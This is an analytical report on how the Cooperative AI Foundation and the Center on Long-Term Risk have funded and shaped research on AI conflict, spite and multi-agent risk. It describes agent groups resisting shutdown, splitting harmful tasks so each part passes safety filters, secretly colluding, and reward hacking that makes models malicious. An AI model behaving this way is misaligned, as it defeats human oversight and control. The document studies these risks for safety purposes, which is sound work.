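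The influence of the conflict-reduction aim is easier to see in the work on propensities. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gives vengefulness and spite as examples, and wants to know how such tendencies arise in training and whether they survive further training. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had been studying how to prevent conflict-seeking preferences since at least 2022, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022). Clifton, who led that research at CLR, was also affiliated with CAIF. Some influence is likely, but CAIF does not credit anyone with the idea, and other researchers who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour could have suggested it.

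### The grants

By July 2025 CAIF had described 17 grants, worth about $3.7 million. (Conversions use rough rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and 10 Swedish kronor to the dollar.) The table groups the grants by the purpose CAIF gives for each. If CAIF mentions a use such as climate policy only as an illustration, the grant counts as general research.

| Stated purpose | Grants | Approximate total | Share of the money |
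|---|---|---|---|
| **General research on cooperation** | 11 | $2.56 million | 69% |
| **Preventing conflict, coercion or spite** | 4 | $0.70 million | 19% |
| **Serving groups of people with different interests** | 2 | $0.45 million | 12% |

The general research includes the 2023 Melting Pot contest and projects on intentions, social norms and ways to measure cooperation. The four grants on conflict went to Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon (FOCAL), to CLR for research on spite, to Hatz for research on coercion, and to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which is studying how interactions between AI agents could threaten international peace. Both grants in the last group went to Harvard, one for humanitarian negotiation and the other for methods of aligning an AI system with a group of people, using either voting or Nash welfare.

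Three grants are hard to classify:

- FOCAL received $500,000. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) describes its research as building an understanding of how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems", but much of the lab's theory applies to cooperation in general. If it counted as general research, the share for conflict would fall from 19 to 5 per cent.
- Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine received $450,000 to study negotiation by language models. CAIF hopes that this will help people defend against models that deceive or coerce, and also lead to better methods of cooperation. The table counts it as general research. Moving it would raise the share for conflict to 31 per cent.
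- Wolfram Barfuss received €172,000 to study when large groups of agents learn to cooperate without anyone designing them to. CAIF mentions climate change as an example of the problem. If this grant belonged with the two at Harvard, their share would rise from 12 to 17 per cent.

How FOCAL is classified matters even more if the total includes the $3 million that CAIF's donor gave FOCAL directly. Under the original classification, research on conflict would then receive about 55 per cent of $6.7 million. Which aim has received more money therefore depends on how FOCAL is classified, and its work serves both aims.

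The Cooperative AI Foundation's later grants were more often about conflict. Only one of its first 12 had a stated purpose related to conflict, compared with three of the next five. Those three were small, together making up about a third of the money for the five. The foundation had made four more grants in 2025 that it had not yet described, and these could reverse the pattern.

### Two grants compared

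Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard received $213,707 for a project on humanitarian crises that runs from 2024 to 2027. In such a crisis, many parties may have to agree before aid can get through. Real coalitions form over many rounds of talks, and humanitarian goals matter throughout, but researchers often model the problem as a game in which players look for the best coalition. Doshi-Velez's team will use multi-agent reinforcement learning to find strategies for building coalitions that serve several goals, and language models to extract the important facts from negotiators' case files. They plan to test the method on non-experts in invented scenarios and on teams of frontline negotiators.

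CLR received £74,344 for a project on "other-regarding goals", which depend on what others want. A spiteful agent has such a goal, because it wants others not to get what they want. Mia Taylor, who was leading the project, planned to test whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal in reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour that fits the goal. If so, developers might be able to make spite less likely by changing the data.

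Success is much easier to recognise in the Harvard project, because researchers can check whether negotiators reach better agreements with the tool. Taylor's project could show that certain data make a model more spiteful in tests, but it would take several more steps to get from that result to a lower risk of astronomical suffering. A funder who demanded direct evidence of benefit would choose the Harvard project.

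CLR had advised CAIF's donor to fund the foundation, and some of that money then went to CLR through the grant for research on spite. That grant was less than 3 per cent of the total for the 17 grants. CAIF also lets its own advisers and affiliates apply for grants, and relies on outside reviewers to help assess their applications.

None of the 17 descriptions estimates what the researchers would have done without the money. The clearest evidence of an effect is a grant of £166,370 that paid for the first postdoctoral researcher at Jakob Foerster's new laboratory at Oxford. FOCAL is also new, but Conitzer had published on safe Pareto improvements before it existed, so the money may have expanded his research more than it changed its direction.

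### Conflict as one failure among three

In February 2025 CAIF published a long report on the dangers of interacting AI systems. Its 44 authors include Clifton, Oesterheld, Conitzer and several of the people who wrote the 2020 DeepMind agenda. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. For example, two robots that work for the same warehouse might block each other's way.
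- Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, like the two negotiating agents that both insist on $7 million.
- Collusion happens when agents cooperate although people do not want them to, as when the pricing agents of rival firms keep prices high.

They also describe seven factors that can contribute to these failures. Agents may have different information or be unable to trust each other's commitments. Competition may favour undesirable behaviour. Small changes can spread through a network, and agents that keep adapting to each other can become unstable. A group may develop goals or abilities that none of its members has, and attackers can exploit weaknesses in how the agents are connected.

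Most of Clifton's causes of conflict fit into this scheme. Private information and commitment problems are separate factors. Threats, extortion and mistaken commitments appear as examples under commitment and trust, and a tendency to harm others could be one of the undesirable dispositions that competition produces. Both 2020 agendas had drawn on Fearon for private information and commitment problems, so supporters of either aim could have suggested those two factors. The attention to extortion and harmful dispositions is closer to CLR's research.

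Hammond and colleagues place catastrophic conflict under conflict in general, which ranges from everyday social dilemmas to military uses of AI, coercion and extortion, rather than giving it a category of its own. They treat some of these dangers as near, reporting that groups of AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle. They also warn that aligning each agent with its owner will not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. But their executive summary does not rank conflict above miscoordination or collusion, and it does not mention astronomical suffering. The authors did not all have to endorse every claim, so the summary is weak evidence of any individual author's priorities.

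The research they suggest also serves both aims. They want developers to test AI systems together instead of one at a time, and to look for dangerous abilities such as manipulation. They also suggest limiting agents' power to make commitments, which would make threats less credible but could also prevent some useful contracts.

### The $10 million call

On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a call for research on large numbers of interacting agents, worth up to $10 million. That is almost three times the value of the 17 earlier grants. The foundation's partners in the call are Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for more ambitious projects.

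The research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, covers four topics:

- Test environments: Researchers need realistic simulations, such as virtual marketplaces, in which many advanced agents can interact for long periods. Dangerous group behaviour must not be able to escape from them.
- Networks of agents: The funders want to know how the traits of individual agents affect a whole group. A group might resist being shut down, for example, or divide a harmful task into parts that each pass a safety filter.
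- Infrastructure: Agents need reliable ways to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments. This is harder than for people, because someone can copy an agent, modify it or delete it.
- Oversight and control: People need methods to detect secret communication, trace a failure to its source and stop it from spreading.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, three papers inspired the call. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* considers what would follow if artificial general intelligence (AGI) first appeared as a network of specialised systems instead of a single one. None of these systems would be generally intelligent alone, but the network could be, because each system would have different tools, data, memory and resources. Testing each system separately might then miss what the group can do. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*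 proposes infrastructure that lets agents make secure contracts automatically, without an intermediary. ARIA expects this to allow new kinds of coordination without concentrating control in one place. The third paper is the multi-agent risks report by Hammond and colleagues.

The funders also credit earlier work by Clifton, by Dafoe and colleagues, and by Critch and Krueger, but catastrophic conflict is a small part of the agenda. War between AI systems is not a listed topic, and threats appear only as one of the risks when agents delegate tasks to other agents. The funders give much more attention to collusion, failures that spread through a network, and abilities that emerge in groups. Researchers could still apply to study safe Pareto improvements under infrastructure, since the funders are especially interested in commitments that depend on each other and reduce the risk of harm.

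CAIF no longer decides alone what counts as important in a funding call like this. Several funders share the cost, and each may set further conditions for the projects it funds. One of their criteria resembles neglectedness, because applicants have to explain why companies are unlikely to solve the problem.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026, and its blog had listed none by 9 September. The call is evidence of what the funders want, but not of which projects they will choose.

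CAIF's smaller programmes also indicate what researchers are studying. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), 240 people applied for its doctoral fellowships, 35 per cent more than in 2025, and 14 were selected. One fellow will study what happens inside AI models when agents coordinate secretly. Another will build agents that act as bait to expose collusion. In the first half of 2026, speakers in CAIF's seminar series included Sauerberg on safe Pareto improvements and Michiel Bakker on automated oversight for democracy.

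### CLR turns to language models

CLR's research changed more than CAIF's. In 2021 it was training small reinforcement-learning agents, as in the paper on normative disagreement. The next year it began to evaluate language models, working on a dataset of questions about cooperation and on ways to generate such questions automatically. It also wanted to learn when models would be capable of the reasoning that a catastrophic conflict requires.

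At the same time, CLR moved from studying the causes of conflict to assessing specific remedies, including surrogate goals and an "overseer's manual". The manual would recommend ways for the people supervising advanced AI systems to keep a system from locking in a dangerous approach to bargaining.

Clifton reported in his review of 2023 that CLR had made progress on commitment races and safe Pareto improvements, though most of this work was not public. CLR had also helped develop Welfare Diplomacy and studied how AI systems might become spiteful. For 2024 he planned a systematic evaluation of language models. He was unsure how much researchers could learn from current models about the systems CLR ultimately wanted to influence, but he wanted the team to get some practice before more advanced models arrived.

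The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) then decided to make experiments on language models its main activity. In its *2025 Plans*, CLR explained that many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. It therefore wanted to do research that these groups would recognise as useful, and hoped to be known as a leader in one area by the end of the year. It considered three subjects: the characters or "personas" that models develop, how several models behave in long interactions, and AI assistants for strategy research.

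The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) chose to study personas. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes its work on emergent misalignment, in which further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious more generally. CLR contributed to the original paper on the subject and later found that training on examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, can have the same effect. In another case, a model became misaligned although its training data contained no misaligned behaviour.

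CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Researchers explicitly request the bad behaviour in the training examples, so the model tends to learn to behave badly when asked rather than in general. CLR reports that Anthropic found this effective against the misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

This research is useful to anyone who wants safe AI. CLR considers a malicious persona an especially worrying alignment failure because a malicious system could cause great suffering even without a rival. CLR's experiments are therefore no longer mainly about conflict between AI systems, although much of its theory still is.

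With grants from CAIF and the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, CLR researched spite in AI models. It first studied how the goals represented in a model's early training affect its later behaviour. It then tested whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games makes a model spiteful. These are games of pure conflict, in which the payoffs always add up to the same total.

When two players divide 10 points, an agent that wants points for itself prefers a 7–3 split in its favor to an equal one, and so does an agent that wants its opponent to do badly. Training on such games rewards both agents equally. They behave differently only in other situations, such as a choice between 5 points each and 4 for itself with 0 for the other player. The self-interested agent takes the first option and a strongly spiteful agent takes the second. CLR had not published its results by the time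 of the review.

CLR's theoretical work had meanwhile become more practical. It began to draft policies that would make AI companies' most powerful systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements. In 2026 it planned to turn these drafts into concrete requests, with advice from people at the companies. It also hoped to hire one to three more researchers to work on personas and one to work on strategy.

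### The risk of making things worse

CLR worries that its proposals could backfire. It has a separate research programme, strategic readiness, to work out when a measure would reliably reduce s-risks and when it might increase them. The programme covers CLR's two main projects, personas and safe Pareto improvements. CLR has found that some attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them.

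Most of this research is not public, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in detail. A measure could also go wrong. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, Bob could end up worse off if threateners ignored his surrogate goal. Research on personas carries a different risk, because someone who knows which training makes a model malicious could use that knowledge to make one.

Caution makes sense if the possible harm is large. Suppose a proposal has an 80 per cent chance of preventing 10 units of harm and a 20 per cent chance of causing 50. On average it prevents 8 units and causes 10, for a net harm of 2. If researchers could first find out whether the proposal was safe, CLR would make it only when it was, for an average benefit of 8. Even with a 50 per cent chance that the answer came too late to use, the average benefit would be 4.

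If the proposal risked causing only 5 units of harm instead of 50, waiting would be a mistake, because making the proposal immediately would have an average benefit of 7, compared with 4 for waiting. CLR plans to watch for real-world developments that would show when it should act.

CAIF's 2025 grant call included a similar rule. CAIF will not fund work if it thinks the added risk outweighs the benefit, and it takes particular care with opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions to influence how others learn. An agent could use this to teach a partner to cooperate or a victim to give in. CAIF gave £10,000 to an opponent-shaping project in 2023 and has not published an assessment of how the project affected both uses.

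### Why the research changed

The arrival of capable language models best explains the change in methods. CLR began evaluating these models in 2022, and CAIF described its grant to Jaques and Levine, which began in 2023, as a response to the models' rapid progress. CAIF's contests also moved from Melting Pot's small learning agents to Concordia's language-model agents. The two organisations made the same change within about two years, as did many researchers with no connection to either. Supporters of cooperative AI would probably have moved to language models even if they had never worked together.

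Language models explain the choice of questions less well, because researchers can use them to study bargaining, as Oesterheld and colleagues did in their tests of surrogate goals, or how a single model becomes malicious. CLR moved its experiments towards how models become malicious, while CAIF and its partners moved towards large groups of agents.

Staff changes may help explain why CLR chose to study personas rather than interactions between several models. CLR had said that the choice would depend partly on its team's skills and interests. Daniel Kokotajlo left for OpenAI in 2022, and three more people left in 2023. Clifton, CLR's leading researcher on conflict, stepped down as executive director in January 2025, around the time CLR made the decision. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor replaced him as managing director and research director, but Taylor left that August, and Niels Warncke now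 leads the experiments. These changes came too late to explain why CLR took up language models, which Clifton had already made a priority.

The evidence on community building is clearer, because CLR said that departures in 2024 and 2025 had affected this work and that it had made much of the work a lower priority during the change of leadership.

CLR was also short of money. In late 2022 it cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30 per cent, and its staff accepted voluntary pay cuts so that its reserves would last six months. A year later it was still $770,000 below its target budget. CLR hoped to win support from a large institutional funder, which would have been a good reason to choose research that outsiders could easily understand. The reason it gave was that it needed to work with the companies and institutes that could put its ideas into practice, though both reasons may have played a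 part.

CLR kept its research on safe Pareto improvements through the cuts and made it one of its two main agendas, even though this research is largely unpublished and much harder to explain to a new donor. If funding alone had decided what CLR worked on, it would probably have dropped this research. The funding shortage more clearly affected how much CLR could do, because it delayed hiring and limited the programmes that introduced new people to s-risks.

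The partnership most directly affected individual projects. CAIF helped pay for the research on spite, and CLR's advice helped FOCAL and CAIF get funding. The partnership's effect on the field's priorities is harder to establish. CLR shared little of its research in these years. In 2022 it had not shown most of that year's work to the people it wanted to influence, and its public series on when technical work on conflict makes a difference attracted little discussion. If CLR influenced CAIF's interest in research on spite, it probably did so through Clifton and other personal contacts, which would leave few traces in published documents.
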